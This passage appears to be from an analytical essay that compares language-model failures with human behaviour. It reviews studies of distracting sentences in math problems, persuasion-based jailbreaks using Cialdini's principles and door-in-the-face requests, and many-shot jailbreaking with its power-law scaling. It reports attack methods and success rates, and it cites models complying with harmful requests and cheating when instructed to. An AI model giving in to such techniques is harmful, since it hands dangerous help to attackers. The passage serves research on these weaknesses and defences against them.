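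Souly and colleagues argue that the overstatement arises because the jailbreaks that make a model most willing to answer also tend to make its answers worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model that had lost its safety training and so rarely refused. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models lowered the quality of Dolphin's answers. GPT-4o also did worse on 171 harmless exam questions when the researchers rewrote them using the same jailbreaks.

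The requests in early tests also caused problems. In AdvBench, which supplied the requests for several of the defence tests described earlier, 24 of the 520 requests are for the same thing. Other collections contain questions that no one could answer, or that models answer without a jailbreak.

The loss of quality is some evidence of why a jailbreak works. A person who had decided to answer would normally answer as well as they could, so an incoherent reply suggests that the input has stopped the model from imitating any particular person. Souly and colleagues saw this loss of quality most often with prompts in unusual encodings. A competent reply to a readable prompt better fits the other explanation, that the prompt only got past a shallow habit of refusing.

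### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Errors on harmless tasks are a cleaner test of whether ordinary text can mislead a model, because refusals don't matter there. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started from 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. A problem about buying fairground ride tickets, for example, might also mention how far a neighbour travels to the bus station. They checked by hand that every added sentence was acceptable English and left the correct answer unchanged.

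The main model tested was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which is close to a pure imitator because it had no training on human feedback. When it reasoned step by step, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of 4,000 versions with an added sentence. Accuracy for text-davinci-003, a related model trained on human feedback, fell from 80% to 68.4%.

Accuracy was much lower in the worst case than on average. The 4,000 versions include about 40 for each original problem, and code-davinci-002 solved only 6 of the 100 problems with every sentence tried. At least one sentence led to a wrong answer on each of the other 94, although the model had got five problems wrong without an added sentence. Someone who could try about 40 plain sentences on each problem could therefore have made this model fail on most of them.

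Sentences that fitted the problem lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it wasn't. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem (68.3% against 76.6%) or a number of similar size to those in the problem (70.2% against 74.6%). A naturalness check would therefore tend to let through the most harmful sentences.

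Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. The correct answer was among the 20 in 99.7% of cases, so the model could nearly always solve the problem but did so unreliably. Even with voting, it solved only 30 of the 100 problems with every irrelevant sentence, and the best method tried solved 45.

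### Sentences meant to mislead on any problem

Shi and colleagues fitted their sentences to particular problems, whereas Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any problem. They had GPT-4o propose additions to problems and tested them on DeepSeek V3, a relatively cheap model that had solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems without any addition. With up to 20 attempts on each solved problem, the search produced a wrong answer on 574, or 35%.

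Rajeev and colleagues then gave the 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger model trained to reason at length before answering. The automatic check marked 114 of R1's answers wrong, which they report as a transfer rate of about 20%. When people read those 114 problems, they found that only 60% still had their original meaning, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 errors, which is a tenth of the 574 and about half the automatic count. Most of the excess came from alterations that changed the question, and so would have changed a careful person's answer too.

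From these results they chose three sentences that have nothing to do with the problem: some advice about saving money, a piece of trivia about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They added each to 225 new problems and ran every problem several times. They report how many times more often the models gave wrong answers than without the sentence:

| Model | Advice | Trivia | Suggested answer | Any of the three |
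|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller model trained on R1's outputs | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The last column is the paper's main result. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the smaller model's reached 8.0%. But this column counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If R1 made independent errors 1.5% of the time and the sentences had no effect, it would fail at least once in three attempts on

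$$1-(1-0.015)^3\approx 4.4\%$$

of problems. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%. Unless the baseline already allows for repeated attempts, the combined figures are almost exactly what chance would produce.

The columns for single sentences are better evidence, and they show a smaller effect. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, but only from about three errors to about seven on 225 problems. The cat trivia, which gave the paper its title, apparently had no effect on R1 and only a small one on the smaller model, although Rajeev and colleagues write in the abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. These figures come from the March 2025 version, which they revised that July.

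The added sentences also made models write longer responses. R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem in 28% of cases, and the same was true of OpenAI's o1 in 26.4%. Some of this would happen without any added sentence, because a reasoning model's answers vary in length from run to run.

### Newer reasoning models

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history, or a misleading passage that a language model had written for the question to each task. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

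| Model | Problem alone | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Tailored passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point drop is about two problems. But all four models did worse in every condition, and the smallest model lost more than 20 points each time.

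Lee and colleagues' most striking figure is an 80.6% fall in the score of a small version of DeepSeek R1 across eleven tasks. The figure comes from a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down a long way. On one task, the model scored only 10.2% before any distraction and 0.8% after it was added. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls by about 45%, which is still a lot. Changing the instructions helped little, unlike in Shi and colleagues' study, but further training that rewarded the model for picking out the useful information did help.

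In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial problems to control exactly what irrelevant material appeared. They found that it affected both the steps a model chose and the accuracy of its arithmetic, and that training on strong distractions helped. *DAGGER* (2026) uses problems in Bangla and adds details about the people and events already in each one, so simple surface checks can't pick out the additions. A perplexity filter would probably miss them too.

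Longer text alone doesn't seem to be the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared three kinds of added clause. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect on accuracy. Filler containing a number lowered accuracy by 5.2 points when the model reasoned step by step and 6.7 points when it answered directly. Clauses that only seemed relevant to the answer lowered accuracy by about 10 points in both cases. The models seem to make most of their extra errors when they treat an irrelevant quantity as part of the problem.

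*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a retest of 2026 models, found that much of the effect may come from badly made questions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses for the retest, and two auditors checked whether each one was irrelevant. One auditor accepted only 12% of the questions and the other 36%. On the questions that either auditor accepted, the fall in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The auditors agreed only weakly about which questions to keep, and so few remained that a modest effect could go unnoticed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* also notes that its clauses may be easier than the original study's handmade ones, which Apple never released. Still, a clause that looks irrelevant to its author may change the question for a careful reader, and Rajeev and colleagues found that this had happened in 40% of R1's apparent failures.

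### Would people make the same mistakes?

Rajeev and colleagues say that people ignore such sentences when told to solve the problem, but they report no test of this. Shi and colleagues didn't test people either, and Lee and colleagues compare their models only with one another. So the claim that these sentences wouldn't mislead people is untested, at least on the problems the models faced.

Studies disagree on whether irrelevant information makes similar problems harder for people. *Word problems*, a review, reports that it lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. Shi and colleagues found that models commonly make the same mistake. However, *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found that irrelevant numbers made no significant difference to pupils in grades 3 to 6.

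Whether irrelevant information hurts adults' performance depends on the person and on how the problem is set out. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of research on probability problems, reports that unnecessary description particularly hurts less numerate people, but that irrelevant numbers did no harm when the problem used clear frequencies. The closest direct comparison with models uses a different task. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues gave people irrelevant instructions and found that people, like models, reliably ignored the instructions and did the underlying task well.

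A proper test would give people the same problems with and without the added sentences, and it wouldn't be expensive. It would also help to remove badly made questions, because the results would show people giving the "wrong" answer where the added sentences had changed a question's meaning.

### Which standard the errors break

A wrong answer to a school mathematics problem always meets the standard of what a person could do, because people often make arithmetic mistakes, including using irrelevant numbers.

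The errors can break the stricter standard, what the demonstrators would do, only if the model makes them at a different rate than the demonstrators would. Code-davinci-002 gave wrong answers to 27.6% of Shi and colleagues' altered problems. If its demonstrators would have got 10% of them wrong, the total variation distance between the model and the demonstrators would average at least 0.176 on these problems. If the demonstrators would also have got 27.6% wrong, the errors are no evidence against the bound. Nobody has measured the demonstrators' error rate, so the model's fall in accuracy from 95% to 72.4% doesn't by itself show whether it broke the stricter standard.

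The strongest models meet the bound more easily. R1 failed on about 3% of Rajeev and colleagues' problems, some of which came from mathematical olympiads, even when the problems came with a suggested wrong answer. Most people would do far worse, so R1 stays well within the bound if its demonstrators are people in general. It could exceed the bound only if they were expert mathematicians who would hardly ever be misled. A developer who had chosen the demonstrators carefully would be concerned with this second case, in which the model imitates a hundred such experts.

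In that case, restricting inputs to "humanlike" text wouldn't help in any sense of the word, because a problem with an unnecessary detail is statistically likely text, a person could easily have written it, and the experts will have seen many such problems at school.

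## Persuasive requests, compared with human compliance

Nobody has measured how often the extra sentences in those mathematics problems would mislead people. Persuasion is easier to compare because psychologists have been measuring since at least the 1960s how often people give in to it. When an expert asks, or when they have already agreed to something smaller, people agree to things they would otherwise refuse. A model that gives in under the same circumstances may simply be imitating people well.

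Restricting models to humanlike input doesn't exclude persuasive requests, because a polite, flattering letter is humanlike in all three senses. A person could also give in to such a letter, so a persuaded model goes beyond human limits only if it gives in more often than its demonstrators would, or to appeals that wouldn't persuade them.

### Cialdini's seven principles

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted the common methods of persuasion into seven principles:

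- Authority: people tend to do what a credible expert or official asks.
- Commitment: people who have taken a position, or agreed to something small, try to stay consistent with it.
- Liking: people prefer to help those they like, such as someone who praises them.
- Reciprocity: people feel that they should return a favour.
- Scarcity: people want a thing more when there is little of it, or little time left to get it.
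- Social proof: people look to what others like them are doing.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as family.

Criminals also use the persuasion techniques on Cialdini's list in *social engineering*, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. The review *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes several attempts to rework the list to fit such attacks better.

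### The experiments with matched prompts

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro, Cialdini and colleagues tested all seven principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. For each principle, they paired a prompt that used it with a similar control prompt that didn't. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

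The group then ran a larger study, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), on three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked only for instructions to make regulated substances. They chose six substances, each from a different category, for which the models had neither always refused nor always complied in a trial run. The study had 126,000 conversations, 500 for each combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt.

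A language model graded each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full one. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, with a correlation of about 0.73. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. These are the rates for each principle, in percent:

| Principle | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
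| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Commitment accounted for about a third of the overall effect. Excluding it, average compliance rose from about 34% to 46%.

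Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that models respond to social pressure much as people do. They suggest two causes. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts and return favours, and a model learns these patterns from it. Developers then train the model on ratings from people, who tend to reward polite and cooperative answers, and this may also teach the model to yield to social pressure.

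If the first cause is the main one, chat models give way to persuasion because they imitate people accurately, and a pure imitator would do the same. If the second is the main one, a pure imitator might be harder to persuade. The studies can't separate the two causes because they tested only chat models, which have had both kinds of training.

### What the control prompts show

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the setting the prompt described, even though they all contained the same six requests and were given to the same three models. This 38-point range is larger than the effect of any of the principles.

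In the published example, the control prompt for commitment is the request alone, and its compliance rate was 47%. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower compliance rates, so asking plainly would apparently have worked better than using any of these four. The matched design measures what a principle adds within a given setting, not whether persuasion works better than a direct question.

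The size of the effects also depends on the wording and the model. In the 2025 study, scarcity raised compliance with the request for an insult from 13% to 85%. In the 2026 study, which used other models and requests, it raised compliance by only nine percentage points. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking of the principles.

Neither study tested people in the model's position, so the parahuman interpretation is based on the direction of the effects. All seven persuasion principles made the models more likely to comply, as they do with people. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but we can infer little from it about whether the models complied more often than people would have.

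### Asking for too much first

The *door-in-the-face* technique is a harder test of the parahuman reading. Someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In Cialdini and colleagues' original field experiment (1975), 50.0% of people who had refused a large request agreed to the smaller one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reviews the later evidence on people. A direct replication in 2021 reproduced the effect, but meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find a much smaller average effect than the original study did. They put the correlation between about 0.07 and 0.15. One gives an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a compliance rate of 16.7% to only about 23%. The effect is strongest for good causes and when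 the same person makes both requests without a delay. An excessive or illegitimate first request can make people less cooperative than if they had heard only the second.

An early attempt to apply this psychology to language models was a 2024 taxonomy of forty persuasion techniques by Zeng and colleagues. It included door-in-the-face only as a way of rewording a single message. According to Jordan, the technique ranked near the bottom, which isn't surprising, since the model had not first refused a larger request.

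Jordan had the models actually refuse. The test used 60 questions, each asking for one unfavourable opinion about a kind of real institution. The large request was an extreme version of the same question, which the models nearly always declined. Jordan compared compliance with the small request in four situations: asked directly, asked after a neutral factual question, asked after the model had refused the large version, and asked after it had refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Each model had 600 conversations in each situation, and an answer counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both said so. The table gives the results for the first three, in percent:

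| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After refusing the large request | Change from asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
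| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

The technique worked on four of Anthropic's models but backfired on the fifth and on the largest OpenAI and Google models tested. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be due to chance. None of the 5,400 answers that followed a large request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so the models on which the technique backfired don't seem to have detected it.

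In the 1975 experiment, the technique worked only when the second request was a concession by the person who had made the first. This part of the human pattern appeared in all nine models, which complied more after a large request on the same topic than after an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. The effect of having just refused any request varied by model. Refusing an unrelated request raised Opus 5's compliance by 16.8 points and lowered Haiku 4.5's by 30.5.

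Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with its last answer. If it has refused to give a factual ranking of institutions, it can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself.

The results cover a single family of 60 questions, all in English and mostly written by a model, and Jordan says they support no claim about persuasion in general. Opus 5 had refused each question at least once in a trial run. Jordan measured the model's direct compliance again for the main test, so selecting refused questions doesn't explain its gain. Eight of the nine models are services that their companies can change at any time, and the figures describe how they behaved in August 2026.

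The technique also failed on a different kind of request. Jordan tried it on questions from public test sets that each model sometimes refused, and it did not significantly increase any model's compliance. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often than when asked directly. Most of these questions asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When a model rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 of the new versions got an answer on all four attempts. So the technique seems to offer little to someone who wants harmful instructions. The reverse approach, escalating gradually from harmless requests, is much more dangerous. Jordan cites studies in which it succeeded in 84% to 94% of attempts on average.

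### Human direction, human size

The effect on Opus 5 is at the top of the human range. Its gain of 36.5 points is slightly larger than the 33.3 points in the 1975 experiment. The average human odds ratio of 1.46 would have raised its compliance from 29.3% to about 38%, but it rose to 65.8%. However, meta-analyses average over many situations, some of which may suit the technique as well as Jordan's questions did with Opus 5.

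The backfires may not be inhuman either. Jordan says they occurred without the excessive first requests that put people off, but this is debatable. The large request also told the model to insult anyone who disagreed with its ranking. Many people would find that excessive and might well be less helpful afterwards. Jordan also says the difference between asking for something usable and asking for an explanation has no human counterpart, but a locksmith may explain how locks fail and still refuse to open a stranger's door.

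The effect of the neutral question is harder to explain in human terms. Haiku 4.5 gave the opinion in 29.8% of conversations when asked directly and in 0.3% when it had just answered a factual question on the same topic. People don't normally become a hundred times less likely to give an opinion after being asked an easy question, although no one has tested this with Jordan's questions.

The differences between models are informative even without human data. After the retreat, Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.7%, a gap of 64.1 points. Suppose that both models were imitating the same group of people, and that a share $h$ of those people would comply. Whatever $h$ is, the two errors must add up to at least the gap:

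$$|0.658-h|+|h-0.017|\;\ge\;0.641$$

So at least one of the two models must be off by 32 points or more. This follows from the triangle inequality for total variation distance, without any experiment on people. The inequality doesn't show which model is off, and applying it here assumes that both models have the same demonstrators. The two companies chose their own training examples and raters, so each model could in principle closely match the people behind its own training, but the two can't both closely match people in general.

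### A human rate with an unusual trigger

A model can also match the human rate for the wrong reasons. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About 37% of participants' answers follow the group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave language models a written version in which five scripted participants answered first. The models followed the group in almost none of the trials.

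Bose then told the models which experiment they were in. This made no difference to two of Meta's Llama models, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of trials. It sometimes stated the correct length before giving the group's answer. It may have reproduced the experiment's famous result from its training data, but Bose cautions that the name of the experiment may instead have worked as an instruction to conform.

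In a version of Asch's experiment with invented symbols instead of lines, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 39.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. The 39.2% rate is very close to the human one, but people in Asch's experiments conformed without knowing what the experiment was about, and a person who did know would presumably be harder to fool. A fair comparison therefore has to check whether the same changes in the situation affect people and models in the same way, as well as compare average rates.

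Some human weaknesses didn't appear. People tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but gpt-oss-120B didn't. The model failed to imitate people here, but this doesn't violate the human bound, which limits only what a model does more often than people would. Bose tested this and most of the other effects on one model, so the results may not apply to others.

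### People in the model's position

A direct test would give people the same job as the model. Researchers would tell them which requests to refuse, send them the same control and persuasive prompts, and count how often they complied. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Cialdini's principles. Researchers couldn't ethically pay volunteers to give out dangerous instructions, but they could give both people and models a harmless rule, like Kim and colleagues' ban on the word "purple".

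The closest existing experiment is in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Players roll a die in private, report the number, and earn one cent per point reported, so anyone can cheat by reporting a six. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else who would report for them. Another 975 people, and several language models, then acted on such instructions.

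When the instructions asked for honest reports, people and models nearly always obeyed. When they asked for full cheating, about half of the people refused and reported honestly, although the researchers paid them to follow the instructions. The models overwhelmingly complied. In *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the study, the researchers put full compliance among people at about 25% to 40%. The difference also appeared in a second task, about tax evasion.

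If ordinary people are the demonstrators, these models broke the stricter standard, because they cheated much more often than people would. They stayed within the limits of what a person could do, since many of the people cheated too. This comparison is better than any of those for persuasion, but it has weaknesses of its own. The instructions used no persuasion technique, the sums of money were tiny, and the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) all date from 2023 and 2024. Adding a strongly worded ban on cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

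Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to moral costs, which people bear when they cheat for somebody else and models don't. Another explanation is that developers train chat models to follow instructions. A model trained only to imitate these 975 people would presumably refuse about as often as they did, so the result may be better evidence about chat training than about imitation.

Comparisons in other areas are less direct. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) notes that 9% to 20% of people fall for fake emails in controlled simulations, and that language models handling email can fail more than 97% of the time. But researchers got the second figure by searching for configurations that made the model fail, so it is a worst case, while the figure for people is an average. A scammer who could search for the worst moment to catch a particular person would also succeed more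 than 20% of the time.

A model could even match people exactly and still be easier to exploit. Suppose that the librarians give way to a certain kind of false letter 10% of the time, and that their imitator does too. A swindler who sends the letter in 22 separate conversations has a chance of

$$1-0.9^{22}\approx 90\%$$

of succeeding at least once, if the model's answers are independent. Sending it to 22 librarians would work equally well only if they never talked to each other. A single librarian would recognise the letter the second time, but most chat models start each conversation afresh. None of these conversations breaks the human bound.

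Imitating people more faithfully won't make models better at resisting persuasive requests, because they will imitate human weaknesses too. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes a method for making models reproduce human patterns of thought, including irrational biases. It acknowledges a "fundamental tension with safety alignment" and recommends adding safety layers before anyone uses such models outside research.

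### Do people resist because they deliberate?

People and models both sometimes give in to persuasive requests, but the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that they decide differently. Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. Many successful jailbreaks make refusing seem unhelpful or unkind. The model then has to choose between helping and preventing harm, and a skilful prompt can make it choose wrongly.

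People often face such conflicts. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that counts for something and what a person ought to do after considering everything. Someone who has promised to meet a friend but comes across a serious accident should break the promise, because preventing harm matters more in this case. According to the psychological theories Millière draws on, people have quick intuitive responses and a slower way of thinking that can notice a conflict and overrule those responses.

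He argues that the usual training gives a model only the first of these. Raters reward good answers to particular prompts, and the model learns to respond well to similar ones. When a new prompt triggers two learned habits, the stronger one wins, and the model has no process for working out which one should. On this view, a model is likely to give in to arguments that a careful person would see through.

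Millière argues that even models that reason before they answer often fail in the same way. He tested DeepSeek R1 on several jailbreaks and found that it sometimes raised a safety concern in its written reasoning, then supplied the harmful material anyway. In a study by Meincke and colleagues, the three models tested sometimes remarked in their reasoning that the user was flattering them, but all seven principles still raised compliance. The researchers infer that the weakness lies deeper than explicit reasoning, but they didn't run the same models with reasoning turned off, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helped.

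Millière's examples come from a few conversations with one model. In the August 2026 audit of defences, that model refused every jailbreak sent as a single message but usually complied when attackers spread a request over several polite messages. The second result fits Millière's argument better than the first.

Millière sees more promise in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o on the StrongREJECT benchmark, but it still failed against 28% of the most effective ones. Millière concludes that the method hasn't solved the problem yet, and his paper doesn't cover the models of 2026.

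Millière grants that even though people can deliberate, they fall for these tricks too, especially when they are tired, busy or upset. But he argues that deliberation still makes people much harder to trick than models, and that officials who handle national secrets are remarkably resistant after training. He also thinks AI systems should be harder to trick than people, just as self-driving cars should have fewer accidents than human drivers.

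The comparison with people is the weakest part of this argument, because Millière offers no measurements of how people respond to the prompts that fool models. He finds it hard to imagine people falling for them, which is probably right for the most absurd prompts but less clear for a plausible letter. The cheating experiment supports him, since people refused much more often than models did. But its instructions were openly dishonest, and people can refuse such instructions out of habit, without deliberating. Millière himself says that security training works partly by building such habits. If good habits are enough to protect people, better habits might also be enough to protect models.

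People can also check a request by means other than reasoning. A librarian who gets an urgent letter from a supposed executor can telephone the solicitor. Suppose that one letter in ten is a fraud, that the frauds look exactly like the real ones, and that the librarians catch every fraud by telephoning. They grant only the 90% of requests that are genuine. An imitator that sees only the letters can't tell the frauds from the real ones, so it can best match the librarians by granting each request with a probability of 90%. It would then grant some fraudulent requests, which its demonstrators never do, even though the letters came from the librarians' own post.

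## Prompts filled with hundreds of examples

A many-shot prompt is a long record of an assistant complying with dozens or hundreds of requests that it should have refused, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. Unlike a persuasive letter, it gives no reason to comply. Each line can be plain prose that a person might have written, so reading the lines one at a time reveals nothing odd.

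### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many-shot prompts rely on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, illustrate this with translation. Given a list of English words paired with their French translations, a model will translate the next English word into French, even if the prompt doesn't explain the task.

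Users rely on this ability, and it has become more powerful as models accept longer prompts. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) report in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the largest windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. The group, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied what happens when someone fills that space with examples of bad behaviour.

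### From 5 examples to 256

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. They tried to elicit three kinds of bad behaviour: help with harmful activities, yes-or-no answers that reveal a malign personality, and insults in reply to harmless questions. For the harmful requests, a classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or not, matching human labels about 98% of the time.

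The harmful requests fell into four categories. These are the attack success rates for the most resistant and least resistant category at each length, in percent:

| Examples in the prompt | Lowest category | Highest category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 64.5 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 |

The longest of these prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Anil and colleagues say the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. That fairly describes the results for harmful requests, but insults took far fewer examples. About eight made Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time, and 256 raised the rate above 90%.

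Models from other companies (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) also gave the malign answer to the personality questions nearly every time when the prompt contained more than about 128 examples. These were yes-or-no questions, so a model only had to repeat the kind of answer it had just seen, and the results are weak evidence of whether those models would have given harmful help. A separate part of the team tested harmful requests on Claude 2.0, using a public benchmark called HarmBench. A prompt with 128 examples succeeded on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best attack that the benchmark's creators had tried on that model.

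### The power law

A success rate near zero conceals a lot, because it is the same whether the model is close to complying or very far from it. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-probability that the model gave to a particular harmful reply, which falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

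$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln P(\text{reply}\mid n\text{ examples})\bigr]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

$C$ sets the starting point, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the examples take effect, and $K$ is a floor that remains however many examples there are.

Suppose that $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$. These values are only for illustration:

| Examples | Negative log-probability | Typical probability of the reply |
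|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 nats | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1 nat | 37% |
| 256 | 0.625 nats | 54% |

With these values, quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative log-probability. Most of the drop comes from the early examples, but the later ones take the reply from very unlikely to more likely than not.

For a long reply, $K$ would be well above zero even if the model had fully adopted the pattern, because the law concerns one particular wording and the same answer can be worded in many ways. A falling curve also doesn't guarantee that an attack ever succeeds. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The negative log-probability fell steadily as they added examples, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

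Anil and colleagues found the same kind of law for in-context learning on six sets of harmless questions about logic, general knowledge and common sense. They suggest that many-shot attacks work by the same mechanism, which would make it hard to stop the attacks without harming a useful ability. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 also had larger exponents on many tasks, so the models that learned best from examples picked up bad behaviour from them more quickly.

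Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model of where a power law could come from. Suppose one component of the network extracts a signal from each example and outputs the average. The average of $n$ noisy signals typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. These differences are positive as often as negative, so to a first approximation they cancel out over many prompts. The remaining effect depends on their square, which shrinks as $1/n$. The probability of success therefore approaches its final value along a power law with an exponent of 1. They left it to future work to test whether real networks operate this way.

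### What safety training changed

Ordinary safety training made Claude less likely to misbehave when the prompt contained few or no examples. In the formula, it raised $C$ but did not lower $\alpha$, so each further example was as effective as before.

In the illustration, if a developer raises $C$ from 10 to 15, the attacker needs 225 examples instead of 100 to bring the negative log-probability down to 1 nat, since $15/\sqrt{225}=1$. In general, multiplying $C$ by $r$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $r^{1/\alpha}$, which here is $1.5^2=2.25$. Lowering the exponent has a much larger effect. With $C$ still at 10, cutting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the number needed from 100 to 10,000.

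An attacker can make up for a higher $C$ with a longer prompt, and context windows have been growing faster than any increase in $C$. They have grown from 4,000 tokens to 10 million, a factor of 2,500, which with an exponent of 0.5 would cancel out a fiftyfold increase in $C$. Anil and colleagues accept that raising $C$ may be enough for a model with a limited context window, but point out that combining the examples with another type of jailbreak lowers $C$ again.

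They then trained models against the attack, using both supervised training, which shows the model good replies, and reinforcement learning. The training data included many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, with a harmless reply after each prompt, and the test prompts had up to 30 examples. Both methods raised $C$ but left the exponent on harmful examples about the same. Neither significantly changed $K$, which a developer would have to raise to protect the model at every prompt length.

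Shortening the context window would limit the attack directly, but users would lose much of what they want a long-context model for. The bound $\varepsilon T^n$ on a perplexity filter does not help either, because it exceeds $10^{91{,}000}$ for a prompt of $n = 70{,}000$ tokens and a threshold of $T = 20$.

### Whose behaviour should the model imitate?

If a transcript shows a librarian giving out readers' private borrowing records 256 times and then being asked for another, it is not obvious what a faithful imitator should write next.

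An imitator that predicts documents should continue the pattern, because whoever wrote the first 256 replies would almost certainly write another like them. But if someone handed the same transcript to one of the hundred careful librarians and asked her to answer the last request, she would probably refuse, and she might ask where the transcript came from. A faithful imitator of her should do the same.

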